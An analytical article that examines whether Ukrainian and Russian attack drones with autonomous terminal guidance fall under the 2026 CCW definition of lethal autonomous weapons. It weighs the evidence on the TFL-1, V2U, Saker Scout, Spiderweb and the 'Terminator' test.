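# Do jamming-resistant drones with autonomous terminal guidance count as lethal autonomous weapons?

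## What does terminal guidance do, and why did jamming make it common?

Both armies in the Russia–Ukraine war fly cheap attack drones whose software steers them through the last few hundred metres without an operator. Campaigners argue that these drones count as lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), broadly defined as weapons that can select and engage targets without human intervention. Militaries and some analysts call them guided munitions, a much older and less controversial category.

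States discuss lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts or bans particular weapons. Its 128 parties decide by consensus. In September 2026, the treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) settled on a working characterisation of LAWS, which appears in paragraph 25 of its report.

### The lost link

Most of these drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, small machines that often carry an explosive charge and that a pilot flies using a live video feed. The pilot's commands and the video both travel by radio. Jamming floods those frequencies with stronger signals, which cuts the drone off from the pilot.

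Jamming tends to cut the pilot's video feed just short of the target, even if the picture has been clear until then. Russian units put portable jammers around valuable equipment, each covering a radius of roughly 200 to 300 metres, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS based on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officers and with manufacturers. At 100 km/h a drone crosses 300 metres in about eleven seconds, during which terminal guidance has to steer it.

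Enemy jamming is the main reason for the software, but hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jammers regularly interfere with Ukrainian drones. CSIS also reports signal delays of two to three seconds, long enough for a fast vehicle to move away before the pilot's correction arrives.

The main alternative is a fibre-optic cable, which the drone unwinds behind it as it flies. Jammers can't block a signal inside a cable, so the pilot keeps control to the end. Euromaidan Press's *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* reports that Russia scaled up this technology quickly, but that it has trade-offs. The obvious ones are that the drone must carry the spool and can't fly farther than the cable reaches.

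### One attack with a target lock

CSIS describes an attack with the VGI-9, which manufacturers named as one of the most widely used targeting systems. The pilot flies the drone to the area manually, watching the video feed. If jamming interrupts the flight, a cruise mode can hold height, speed and direction until the drone has left the jammed area. The pilot then searches for a target, such as a truck, confirms by eye that it is the right one, and switches on the target lock.

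From there the software flies the drone, tracking the marked object in the video image and steering towards it until impact. While the radio link lasts, the pilot can still adjust the path slightly, for instance towards the thinner armour of a tank. When the link fails, the drone continues without the pilot, who by then has usually lost the video as well.

The guidance software can lose its target, especially a small or distant one. A drone programmer in Ukraine's National Guard told Euromaidan Press that reliability drops quickly when a target is only a few pixels wide. Image trackers in general can also switch from one object to a similar one beside it, such as the next truck in a convoy. How often that happens in combat is unknown, since neither army publishes a rate. Even with a good lock, operators told CSIS to expect a hit within a "reasonable impact radius", which means the drone should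 hit the tank but not necessarily its weak spot.

The most serious problem is that nobody can call off the strike once the link is lost. If an ambulance then pulls up beside the truck, the pilot can't see it or do anything about it. CSIS writes that Ukrainian practice lets operators override autonomous functions, but they can do so only while the link holds, and the software is meant for when the link fails.

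### Four functions

People use "autonomous" for almost anything that such software does. It helps to separate four functions, which makers can combine in one drone.

| Function | What the software does | Who picks the individual target |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tracking | Keeps the drone flying at an object that the operator has marked | The operator |
| 2. Re-finding | Looks for the marked object again after losing it, then resumes the attack | The operator, if the software finds the same object |
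| 3. Proposing | Recognises members of a class, such as "tank", and offers them to the operator | The operator, who accepts or refuses |
| 4. Machine selection | Searches an area and strikes whatever fits the class | The weapon; people set the class and the area |

Tracking, re-finding and proposing all need a person to choose the individual target, but machine selection does not. The law professor Aurel Sari draws much the same distinction in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), between an operator who sends a weapon against a specific target and one who tells it to find members of a category. The first operator can check before launch that the target is a military objective, while the second has no particular object to check yet.

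Finding a lost target again is harder when similar objects are nearby. If a lone tank in a field disappears behind smoke, picking it up again is a simple task. In a column of ten tanks, the software has to identify which of ten near-identical shapes the operator chose. If it gets that wrong, the drone hits a tank that nobody chose. The operator's decision still limits what the drone looks for, but it no longer guarantees which object the drone strikes.

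Proposing depends on automatic target recognition, software that labels objects in sensor data by class. Militarnyi's *Ukraine’s Interceptor Drones Receive Modules That Automatically Target Shahed Drones* describes a Ukrainian module for shooting down Shahed attack drones. Its software spots a drone in the thermal image and outlines it in green, while the pilot keeps flying and decides how to intercept. The maker said it was also working on an automatic strike decision, which would move the product to machine selection. Recognition is still unreliable, at least for some users. An officer of Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces told Euromaidan Press that in battlefield tests AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that good pilots could see.

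Machines select targets outside the war too. *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* (Amir, 2026) reports that a Swedish drone chose and hit a target, relying on a map that a human had drawn. This doesn't establish whether drones such as the Ukrainian Saker Scout or the Russian V2U have selected their own targets in combat.

### The Fourth Law's TFL-1

The best-documented module is the TFL-1, made by The Fourth Law, a Kyiv company that Yaroslav Azhnyuk set up in 2023. It takes over for roughly the last 500 metres of flight. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test in which the pilot selected a car that an employee was driving, saw on the monitor that the drone had locked on, and let go of the stick. The drone, which carried no explosive, then flew itself to the car. The head of the test team told NPR that humans select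 the target.

On that account, a person chooses the target and TFL-1 tracks it. But the head of the test team said that its neural network recognises vehicles, tanks and flying objects from combat footage, and Azhnyuk told NPR that the same kind of technology can be used "to choose a target autonomously". When CSIS spoke to the company, it was already testing automatic targeting, one of five steps on its road map to full autonomy. So a TFL-1 drone is at the low end of the scale because of how its maker has set it up and how units use it. Its basic equipment, a camera and a small computer, does not obviously limit it to that level.

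Terminal guidance is cheap. CSIS put the module at $50 to $100, and DroneXL (2026) gives around $70. A complete Vyriy-10 drone with the module built in cost 18,500 hryvnias, about $450, when mass production began, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (2025). The company says TFL-1 adds about 10% to the price of a drone. The published prices suggest nearer 15%, unless one subtracts the price of the ordinary camera that the module replaces.

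Terminal guidance has spread at that price. Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, by CSIS's count, or about one for every two hundred of the nearly two million drones it built that year. *The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Merge* (Stanislavova, 2026) reports that more than 70 Ukrainian military units were using The Fourth Law's guidance in combat by December 2026. Units had an extra incentive to use it, because a confirmed strike with a TFL-1 drone earned bonus points that they could spend on equipment. The Defence Ministry was still saying in September 2026 that the technology needed scaling up, so DroneXL probably overstates its spread in calling last-mile targeting standard practice across Ukraine's FPV fleet as early as October 2025.

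### How much better do the drones hit?

The usually quoted rise in the success rate, from around 10–20% to around 70–80%, comes from the CSIS study, and nobody seems to have formally measured it. CSIS describes no count of launches and hits. It says that several interviewees from Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed the numbers were correct, and some of those companies sell the product.

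The size of the gain also depends on the pilot's skill. Front-line operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones have a 10 to 15% success rate, but that highly skilled pilots reach 30 to 50%. A 75% success rate would be five or six times a novice's and about double an expert's. CSIS describes the improvement as "three to four times", which fits its own figures only if the starting rate is at the top of the 10–20% range.

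The manufacturer claims less, saying that TFL-1 makes strikes two to four times as effective. Azhnyuk gave that range to Litnarovych, writing for UNITED24 Media, in September 2025, and the company was still giving it in December 2026. Colonel Ruslan Shevchuk, a brigade commander whose pilots had flown with the module since March 2025, told dev.ua that "it is a system that really works", but gave no figures. RBC-Ukraine, relaying the French newspaper *Le Monde*, reports that the first ten test launches all hit. That result is statistically compatible with a true hit rate as low as about 70%, and the rate in combat may differ from the rate in tests.

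Ukraine ran its first large test of such modules under common rules only in September 2026. *Минобороны и Brave1 испытали дроны с ИИ-донаведением* (Александр, 2026), which relays the Defence Ministry's account, reports that seven companies took part. Each drone had to fly two kilometres, lock on to a moving, lightly armoured vehicle from at least 500 metres away and hit it with the pilot's hands off the controls. Two hits in three attempts counted as a pass, and six of the seven companies passed. The test is better evidence than interviews that the technology works, but it shows little about how often it hits, because a drone that hit only half the time would have an even chance of passing. The ministry also said that hits with AI guidance had risen tenfold since January, but did not give the starting number.

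Neither the press coverage of the test nor the ministry's statement makes clear whether a person or the drone selected the vehicle. РБК-Україна's headline, *Дрон сам знаходить і знищує ціль* ("The drone finds and destroys the target itself"), would mean machine selection, but the article describes a lock followed by hands-off flight, which is tracking. The ministry's statement says that the drone "detects" the vehicle and that a person decides on use.

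### Older weapons on the same scale

None of the four functions began with this war. The usual comparison for a target lock is the Javelin, an American anti-tank missile. The gunner finds a tank in the sight, locks the missile's infrared seeker on to it and fires, and the missile then homes in by itself while the gunner takes cover. The Javelin is the standard example of a fire-and-forget weapon, which needs no further input after launch at a target chosen by a person. Scroll.media's *Vyriy and The Fourth Law Launch Mass Production of Autonomous Drones* uses the same term for TFL-1. Both the Javelin and TFL-1 belong under tracking. American policy classes such weapons as "semi-autonomous", meaning that they are meant to engage only the targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected.

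The one real difference is that a Javelin gunner locks onto the target before launch, while a drone pilot locks on in mid-flight, through a video feed that may be poor. But the pilot sees the target from much closer and can often take a second look. This difference doesn't seem to make the drone more autonomous than the missile.

The SPICE-250, a guided bomb from the Israeli company Rafael, is harder to place on the scale because its position depends on the mission. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Sari explains that the bomb's automatic target recognition mode learns what a type of target looks like before the strike, then compares that with the view from its seeker. Users set a policy for whether the bomb may go on to secondary targets. Sari treats this mode as the machine singling out the object, which puts it under machine selection. The same bomb aimed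 at one particular building would belong much lower on the scale.

Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition in service since the 1990s, is the clearest case of a machine selecting its own target. A loitering munition circles over an area until it finds a target, and Harpy is designed to find air-defence radars. A crew can launch it into an area without knowing where any radar is. It detects radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile systems and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People have decided in advance that such radars are lawful targets, but no one has chosen the particular radar it hits.

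Harpy's targets are easier to identify than a camera drone's, however. An active air-defence radar emits a signal that few other things produce, and it is a military object by nature. A camera drone identifies targets only by appearance, and an army pickup can look exactly like a farmer's. ZIR, a Ukrainian recognition kit in the CSIS study, identifies tanks, artillery and air-defence systems, and its list of target types also includes infantry, minivans and civilian cars.

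## What have these drones done without a human in the Russia–Ukraine war?

Three kinds of drone in this war have reportedly picked their own targets: the Ukrainian Saker Scout, the Russian V2U, and a batch of Ukrainian quadcopters with a "Terminator" mode. People often add Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's raid on Russian bombers in June 2025, to this list because the security service behind it said some of the drones used AI. The evidence that a drone chose its own targets is strongest for the V2U, and even there it is indirect.

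| Case | What the software reportedly did | Who says so | Evidence of machine selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saker Scout, 2023 | Found and attacked military vehicles (machine selection) | The maker | Weak: the maker's word |
| V2U, 2025 | Searched for targets and selected them (machine selection) | Ukrainian military intelligence | Moderate: captured drones, the later ones without a radio link |
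| Operation Spiderweb, 2025 | Flew on to a preset target after losing the signal (close to tracking) | Ukraine's security service | None |
| "Terminator" test, about 2024 | Attacked anything it recognised in an area (machine selection) | The developer | Weak: the developer's word, and bodies found afterwards |

CSIS found in its study of Ukraine that Ukrainian sources often use "autonomous" to mean "unmanned", which makes some claims sound stronger than they are. Scientific American's *Lethal AI Weapons Are on the Rise. What’s Next?*, from April 2024, quotes the Ukrainian commander Yaroslav Honchar as saying that the country "already conducts fully robotic operations, without human intervention". He might have meant that machines selected the targets, or only that no soldiers were present. That December, Ukrainian forces attacked near Lyptsi, north of Kharkiv, with dozens of ground robots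 and FPV drones and no infantry. Although the attack was fully unmanned, people steered the machines remotely.

### Saker Scout

In October 2023, New Scientist and Forbes reported that the Scout, a quadcopter built by the Ukrainian company Saker, was attacking Russian forces without an operator. The drone had entered service about a month earlier and carries three kilograms of bombs up to 12 kilometres. Robophilosophy's *Autonomously Attacking Drones*, a summary of the Forbes article, calls the reported attacks the first acknowledged use of such technology.

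The Scout's software recognises 64 types of military object, and Saker can add others through updates. The Decoder, citing New Scientist, reports that the drone attacks only objects such as tanks, not people, though the explosion may kill the crew. At the time, nobody had confirmed any casualties.

Saker described more limited use than the headlines suggested, telling reporters that the autonomous mode was in use on a "small scale", which The Decoder describes as testing. DroneXL (2023) also describes a more ordinary role for the Scout, in which it finds targets for FPV teams and people check the targets before attacking. In that role the Scout proposes targets, which is the third of the four functions. Only the rarely used autonomous mode would count as machine selection.

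The only source for the autonomous strikes is the company that sells the drone, and a newcomer to the arms trade gains a lot from being first. But if the company were simply boasting, it would have had little reason to add that it hardly used the mode. The claim is also technically plausible, since software in 2023 could recognise a tank in a video image and steer towards it. However, nobody seems to have published a date, a place or footage that could be used to check any of the strikes.

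Unmanned Airspace's *Ukraine deploying attack drones without human oversight?* calls the reports' claim "somewhat spurious" because an artillery shell also kills people whom nobody individually chose as targets. That is true, but a gun crew still decides where to aim, whereas the Scout's autonomous mode would select which tank to attack.

The mode doesn't appear to have spread. CSIS's later study of Ukraine found that people still decided whether to engage. This makes routine use unlikely, though it doesn't rule out a few early strikes.

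### V2U

The V2U is a propeller-driven Russian loitering munition with a 2.9-kilogram warhead. Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) dates its first known combat use to February 2025, in Ukraine's Sumy region. By mid-May Russia was launching as many as 30 to 50 a day, according to Serhii Beskrestnov, a Ukrainian expert who works closely with the military and has inspected recovered drones.

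On 9 June 2025 Ukraine's military intelligence directorate, the HUR, published a breakdown of the drone's parts. It said the key feature was the drone's "ability to autonomously search for and select targets" (quoted in Hubina, 2025, *Ukrainian intelligence reveals components of new Russian AI-powered drone*). That ability would count as machine selection. Later Ukrainian reports, including Ukrinform's *Ukraine’s forces shoot down Russia’s new AI-powered drone in Donetsk region*, repeat the phrase almost word for word but add no evidence for the claim.

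The HUR examined captured drones, which provide better evidence than a company's claims. It found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small computer that can run image recognition in flight, along with a good camera, a 128-gigabyte drive and a laser sensor pointing at the ground. A drone could use these parts to search for targets. But the HUR also thinks the V2U navigates by comparing the camera's view with stored images of the terrain, and a drone that did only this would need much the same equipment. According to Calibre Defence, the V2U could find and attack Ukrainian forces by itself if its developers had trained the models well enough, which can't be determined from the parts alone.

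The drones that the HUR described also had a modem and a Ukrainian SIM card. An operator could take over the V2U through the mobile network and fly it like any other FPV drone, as UNITED24 Media also reports. A person may therefore have picked the target in any attack in this period.

The HUR is Ukraine's military intelligence agency, and a Russian drone that seeks targets on its own using an American chip helps Ukraine argue for tighter export controls. This is no reason to doubt the HUR's parts list, which outsiders can compare with photographs, but its statement about target selection calls for more caution.

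#### The attack on Velykyi Burluk

The best-known behavioural evidence about the V2U is an attack in May 2025 on Velykyi Burluk, in the Kharkiv region. Beskrestnov reported that seven V2Us apparently detected vehicles near a parcel depot and people at a nearby market, formed a circle and then dived. He thought colours painted on their wings helped the drones recognise one another.

If the drones did choose those targets, Long War Journal suggests that the software may have been unable to tell civilian vehicles from military ones, or that the Russians may have programmed it to attack civilian vehicles because Ukrainian troops often drive them. It is also possible that an operator saw the vehicles over the mobile network and chose them. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* (2026) says that the group deviated from a preplanned mission. That would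 suggest the operator hadn't planned to attack the vehicles, but the operator could still have decided to do so during the flight. It's also unclear how anyone outside the Russian unit would know what the plan was.

#### The missing modem

The CSIS study found that V2Us Ukraine intercepted in June and July 2025 contained modems, but those intercepted in October and November had no modem or any other means of outside communication. After launch, nobody could have steered these later drones, watched their video or approved a target.

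Crews could still use these drones in two ways. They could load a specific target before launch, as coordinates or a picture, and the drone would fly to it much as a cruise missile does. Or they could set an area and a list of target types, and leave the choice to the software. Strikes on moving vehicles would be strong evidence that the software chose the target, because nobody can enter a truck's future position before launch. But the only attack CSIS describes in detail is the May attack, when the drones probably still had modems.

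CSIS also reports that the V2U runs YOLOv5, a freely available object-detection program that normally draws a box around each object in an image and labels its class, such as "truck". This is hard to reconcile with CSIS's statement that the drone recognises things by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". If that statement is right, the V2U's "selection" may be quite crude. It would also be more dangerous to civilians, because a bus contrasts with the road as much as an army lorry does.

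CSIS concludes that Russia has "likely fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat". Other specialists disagree. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (2025) came out a week before the HUR's announcement, but Kateryna Stepanenko, a Russia researcher at the institute, remained sceptical in 2026. She told Euromaidan Press that the "automatic decision-making component is still missing" and that Russian operators had to determine the target. A developer for Ukraine's National Guard told the same outlet that both sides already had the capability but did not use it widely.

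The V2Us of late 2025 had no modem, which makes it more likely that the drones chose their own targets than that an operator did. For earlier V2Us, the evidence fits either explanation about equally well.

### Operation Spiderweb

On 1 June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) attacked Russian air bases with FPV drones that it had smuggled into Russia by truck. The drones sat inside wooden cabins whose roofs opened by remote control. According to UNN's summary of a Wall Street Journal report, 117 drones took off and pilots in Kyiv guided them over the mobile network.

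The talk of AI comes from a short statement that the Security Service of Ukraine (SBU) released on 4 June, *SSU releases unique footage of special operation ‘Spider Web’*, which describes a mix of AI algorithms and manual control. According to the statement, some drones lost their signal and "switched to a pre-planned route using AI", and their warheads then went off automatically when they reached "a specific target".

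The SBU didn't say how many "some" was or identify any aircraft that such a drone had hit, so outsiders don't know of any Spiderweb strike that relied on the software. The defence intelligence company Janes notes in *Operation Spiderweb* (2025) that the drones could fly themselves to programmed waypoints, but it thinks operators probably took manual control once the drones reached the bases.

The fallback may not have needed much AI. The drones used ArduPilot, open-source autopilot software that hobbyists have used for years. According to Chatham House's *Ukraine’s Operation Spider’s Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025), it kept drones on course when pilots lost the signal. Chatham House also relays reports that the Ukrainians used old Russian aircraft in museums to train software to hit the planes' weak spots. That would be real terminal guidance, and such software could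 in principle pick whichever bomber it detected first. But by the SBU's account, people set the target and the route beforehand, which puts the fallback close to tracking. The automatic warhead doesn't change that assessment, since an ordinary shell also explodes on contact.

Stepanenko told Euromaidan Press that after the raid the Russians repainted aircraft and put tyres on them, which might confuse a drone looking for a familiar shape. So Russia seems to have taken the software seriously, though these precautions would make sense even if pilots had flown every drone by hand.

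Spiderweb has far more physical evidence than the other cases, and it shows that the SBU's figures need checking:

| Source | Aircraft hit or damaged, including those destroyed | Destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| SBU, June 2025 | 41 | "Most" |
| SBU, later web page | 41 | 41 |
| Janes, from video and satellite images | 14, and possibly 8 more | 12 |
| US officials | Up to 20 | About 10 |

The American estimate comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-Ukraine hit fewer Russian planes than it estimated, US officials say* (2025). Janes could count only damage visible in pictures, so it may have missed lighter damage, but the two outside estimates are close to each other and about half the SBU's. The Security Service of Ukraine's later page, *June 1, 2025*, describes the aircraft as "destroyed" rather than "hit". It also describes all 117 drones as attacking four airfields, while Janes describes a fifth attack,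 on the Ukrainka base, which failed when munitions exploded on the way. Since the SBU exaggerated its successes, it may also have used the term "AI" too loosely.

### The "Terminator" test

In June 2026 New Scientist reported what would, if true, be the clearest case of machines selecting people as targets. According to dev.ua's *In Ukraine, fully autonomous Terminator drones destroyed Russians*, the source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a co-owner of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center. He described a single test with ten quadcopters about two years earlier.

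Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a contested town west of Bakhmut. The drones flew towards the front and switched to "Terminator" mode. They cut their communications, searched a set area and attacked what they found. Niles reports in *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* that Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist "everything it sees will be killed".

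In this account, people chose the area, the time and the rules, and they launched the drones. But Smith writes in *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* that the human decided only that anything the machine identified inside that area was open to attack. If the account is true, the machine, not a person, selected the two soldiers who reportedly died, using an extremely broad description of the target.

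The quadcopters sent back no video, so nobody watched the attack. The company flew remotely piloted drones to the area afterwards and found two dead Russian soldiers and a destroyed truck. Chasiv Yar was a battlefield, so artillery or an ordinary FPV drone could have killed the soldiers and destroyed the truck. To connect the bodies with the test, one would want at least a picture of the same spot from just before the launch. It's also unclear what the rest of the ten drones hit, if anything.

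Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) says that a manufacturer "has confirmed" the killings, but the manufacturer was the original source of the claim, so its word is not confirmation. At a news conference, Ukrainian officials said that AI helps to identify targets but that people have the final say. Ukrainian military officials did not answer New Scientist's questions, but their silence is weak evidence either way. Ukraine officially does not field weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, so it would have good reason to keep quiet about a real test.

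Kokhanovskyy's own interests also gave him reasons both to invent his account and not to. He makes drones, and a reputation for the most advanced ones is good for business. But it would be awkward for an arms maker to invent a story about a weapon that might have killed a soldier who was trying to surrender, or a Ukrainian who had wandered into the area.

His story is plausible even if the drone's image recognition was poor, because attacking everything that looks like a person or a vehicle takes much less recognition than telling a Russian truck from a Ukrainian one. Smith argues that the hardware and models were available, so such a test required a decision about doctrine more than an engineering breakthrough. The story is more specific than Saker's, but its only source is a man with drones to sell.

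### Why strike video seldom shows who chose the target

Both armies publish videos of drone strikes, which typically show a vehicle growing larger until the picture cuts out. The video would look much the same whether a pilot flew the drone the whole way, software took over after a target lock, or software picked the vehicle itself. A box around the vehicle doesn't help much in distinguishing these cases, because either the pilot or the software could have put it there. The pilot or the software may also have chosen the target before the clip begins.

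Experts can sometimes tell from footage whether a human was steering. ZALA Aero, the Russian maker of the Lancet loitering munition, credited it with hitting fast Ukrainian sea drones, which suggested capable terminal guidance. Ukrainian technical specialists who looked at the footage told CSIS that the manoeuvres looked more like a human operator's. But knowing who steered a drone doesn't show who chose the target, since a TFL-1 drone, for example, steers itself to a vehicle that its pilot has picked.

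Published video is also a biased sample, because it favors drones that kept their link to the operator. A drone that explodes on its target destroys any recording on board, so the footage normally has to be sent by radio or cable during the flight. Ukrinform's *SBU shows new footage from Operation Spiderweb* describes a video of one drone's entire flight, from the roof of a cabin to a Tu-22M3 bomber at the Belaya base. The link presumably held throughout, so a pilot could have been in control the whole time. The Spiderweb drones that lost their signal would have left no such video, and neither would the "Terminator" quadcopters.

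Captured drones are more useful. Zak Kallenborn, a security analyst at CSIS, told Scientific American that inspectors could examine the code of drones that had been shot down. He also said that "changing a couple lines of code" could be enough to let the machine make the decision, so inspectors may not be able to tell from one captured drone how others of the same model behaved. Ukrainian developers encrypt their software to stop the Russians from copying it, which would also hinder an inspector. The best evidence would be an unexploded drone with readable software and a log of its last flight. Nobody seems to have published such a log for any of these four cases.

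## Which of these drones fall under the definition that states agreed in 2026?

The definition covers a drone that searches an area for anything matching a description, but not one that flies itself at a target its pilot has chosen. Drones that can do both are harder to classify, as are drones whose crews haven't said how they used them.

### The American directive

The US Department of Defense drew a similar line earlier, in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive defines an autonomous weapon system as one that can select and engage targets after activation without further help from an operator. Semi-autonomous systems, which include fire-and-forget missiles such as the Javelin, are "intended to only engage" targets or specific target groups that an operator has picked. They may use terminal guidance as long as the operator keeps control over target selection.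 They may also lock on after launch if crews use tactics that make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. A TFL-1 drone used in the usual way is semi-autonomous under this definition.

A "specific target group" means a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks. A model of tank is too general to qualify.

The two definitions overlap because one depends on what the weapon can do and the other on how people intend to use it. A drone with a search mode that nobody plans to use arguably meets both. The Pentagon handles this by requiring three senior officials to approve weapons with both kinds of mode before formal development and again before fielding, with exceptions mainly for supervised defensive systems.

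These definitions may be about to change. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* reports that a presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* described the update as pending and argued for tightening the existing definitions. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline or what it changed, so any comparison has to use the 2023 text.

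The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) defines an autonomous weapon more briefly, as one that selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. The ICRC (2026) called the draft of paragraph 25 "workable and principled" and urged states not to narrow it.

### Paragraph 25, phrase by phrase

The GGE adopted its report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, on 4 September 2026. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari quotes and analyses the opening of paragraph 25 of the report, which covers weapons and technological components "operating together". The combination must be "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target", with a result that includes "loss of life", and no "human being operating the system" may intervene.

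The phrase "capable of" matters most for these drones. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, put his understanding of it on record shortly before the adoption. According to the United Nations transcript, which speech-recognition software produced, he said that the phrase governs everything after it and that a system's purpose or primary function doesn't matter. China had wanted to cover only systems designed primarily to kill people, because it worried that a device for lighting up a battlefield might otherwise count if it could hit someone. In den Bosch answered that armies often find new uses for weapons, such as an 88-millimetre anti-aircraft gun that proved very good at destroying tanks (United Nations, 2026, transcript of the 31 August debate). A test based on design would be even weaker for drones, since a software update can change what they do.

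The adopted definition covers only weapons that identify, select and engage a target, as did the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025). The group's provisional text of November 2024 had "identify and/or select", according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), so a weapon that did only one of the two before engaging might have counted. A drone with a target lock does not meet the adopted definition because the pilot identifies and selects the target and the drone only engages it. Software that proposes targets does some of the identifying but leaves the selection to a person.

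The adopted wording uses "loss of life" instead of "with lethal force", which in den Bosch had proposed on 31 August. Panama had asked what "with lethal force" would mean for a civilian who lost a limb but survived, and Austria had objected that the term isn't common in the law of war. The adopted wording doesn't exempt drones that attack only objects, as Saker's Scout reportedly does, because a bomb that destroys a crewed vehicle can kill the crew. Under sub-paragraph (b), a system stays inside the characterisation even if a particular use kills nobody.

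Interceptors are harder to classify. A drone that picks out Shahed attack drones by itself targets unmanned machines, but its explosive could kill a person, and on in den Bosch's reading that capability is probably enough to meet the definition. Czechia, worried about this kind of result, had asked the group not to include air defences or the vehicle protection systems that must react to incoming fire almost at once. The statement in den Bosch made on 4 September contains no exemption for defensive weapons.

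The phrase "operating together" could also widen the definition's scope. In den Bosch said it meant the same as the older phrase "functionally integrated", but Sari questions this on EJIL: Talk!. In a network, one sensor may find the target, another may confirm it and a third machine may strike, and the combination can change from one attack to the next. For example, a scout drone that passed a truck's position straight to an attack drone might form one autonomous system with it, even if neither drone could both find and strike the truck alone.

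The wording on human intervention leaves some doubt about whether supervised weapons count. American policy counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it. Paragraph 25 probably leads to the same answer, because a drone that can choose and strike a target without help still has that capability while a pilot is watching.

### Choosing a class or choosing a target

Under sub-paragraph (a), a weapon stays inside the characterisation if people only set a class of targets, or the characteristics of one, in advance. Without this rule, a state could argue that a human had chosen the target because a programmer once entered "tank" as a target class. The weapon is outside the characterisation if the people planning, deciding on or carrying out the attack determine the specific target or the specific group of targets. The text might otherwise cover fire-and-forget missiles that armies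 have owned for decades.

States argued mostly about the exclusion, particularly the word "group". Bangladesh feared that "specific group of targets" would let a weapon choose individuals within a broader category. It preferred "group of specific targets", which would mean a person had chosen every member. Mexico wanted to drop "group" and refer only to the specific target or targets. In den Bosch deliberately kept his word order, explaining that Bangladesh's version would treat each member as an individual target and make "group" redundant.

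Norway then tried to clarify the phrase with examples (United Nations, 2026, transcript for 1 September). A vehicle with a particular licence plate would be a specific target. A convoy of enemy tanks moving down a particular road would be a specific group, even if nobody had singled out the individual tanks. But three named combatants in different parts of the battlefield would not be a specific group, so on Norway's reading a weapon sent after all three would still fall within the characterisation. This is odd, because a person has chosen each of the three. It would rarely matter for an FPV drone, which can hit only one target.

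In den Bosch's recorded understanding of 4 September is close to Norway's convoy example. Under it, a specific group is one that the attackers have determined themselves, such as a particular formation they have identified. If they set only a category and the system selects which objects to strike, the exclusion doesn't apply. The American directive uses nearly the same example of a formation. No delegation disputed his account before the meeting ended, but their silence so late in the negotiation doesn't mean they agreed with it.

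#### Choices that go stale

Ireland called the exclusion a loophole, arguing that an operator's assessment of a target gets worse the longer the weapon operates and the farther it travels. For example, a truck that carried ammunition at noon may be carrying wounded soldiers by evening. Ireland backed Brazil's proposal to make the exclusion also depend on the moment and circumstances of the attack.

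In den Bosch tried adding "and the moment of engagement", aimed at weapons that lie dormant long after someone has set their targets. According to the United Nations transcript, Britain objected that nobody fixes the exact moment for mines, loitering munitions or even precision-guided munitions, and suggested "circumstances of engagement" instead. Singapore replied that operators can anticipate circumstances but can't determine them, since the weather and the enemy both change. Israel opposed the extra condition, arguing that a person has already made the critical judgment when they pick the target. China thought the phrase would cover many weapons that aren't autonomous.

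In his statement of 4 September, In den Bosch explained the target and the group but didn't mention timing or circumstances, so the statement is little help with a choice that was sound at launch but is now out of date. This problem is usually small for an FPV drone, because the software takes over for seconds, but much bigger for a loitering munition that may fly for an hour.

### Four drones

Suppose a pilot finds a tank, confirms it by eye and locks on, and a jammer then cuts the link. The drone falls outside paragraph 25 because it engages the tank but doesn't select it. The exclusion would cover it in any case. If the drone loses the tank in smoke and hits the one beside it, this looks more like a guidance failure than machine selection, since the same thing can happen with homing missiles. The Pentagon calls such a result an "unintended engagement".

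A drone sent to hit any armoured vehicle in an area falls under the definition. Limits on the area and time narrow the set of possible targets but don't specify one. The answer could change if the crew had watched four vehicles park along a tree line and sent the drone to attack those four. The software might run the same way on both missions. The missions differ in what the crew knew at launch, which an inspector can't determine from the wreckage.

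The third drone loses its signal over a row of bombers at a named airfield. If the pilot had already marked one, the case is the same as the locked tank. If not, the software picks a bomber from the row, which is machine selection in the ordinary sense. Even then, the drone is probably outside paragraph 25 if planners had seen and chosen that row beforehand, because the parked aircraft would resemble Norway's convoy. Bangladesh's wording would have required planners to choose each aircraft.

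But planners might have programmed the drone only to hit "any heavy bomber at this base", without knowing whether any were there. That instruction describes a class of targets inside an area, not a specific group, even though it names the airfield. If planners relied on satellite pictures from the previous week, the case would fall somewhere between the two, and Ireland's point about stale choices is a strong one there.

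The hardest case is a drone that can search for targets but whose unit uses it only with a target lock. On the capability reading, this drone falls under the definition because it can identify, select and engage targets without help. That reading matches in den Bosch's statement that "what matters is what a system is capable of doing". It is also practical for the officials who review new weapons, since they have to classify a drone before anyone has used it.

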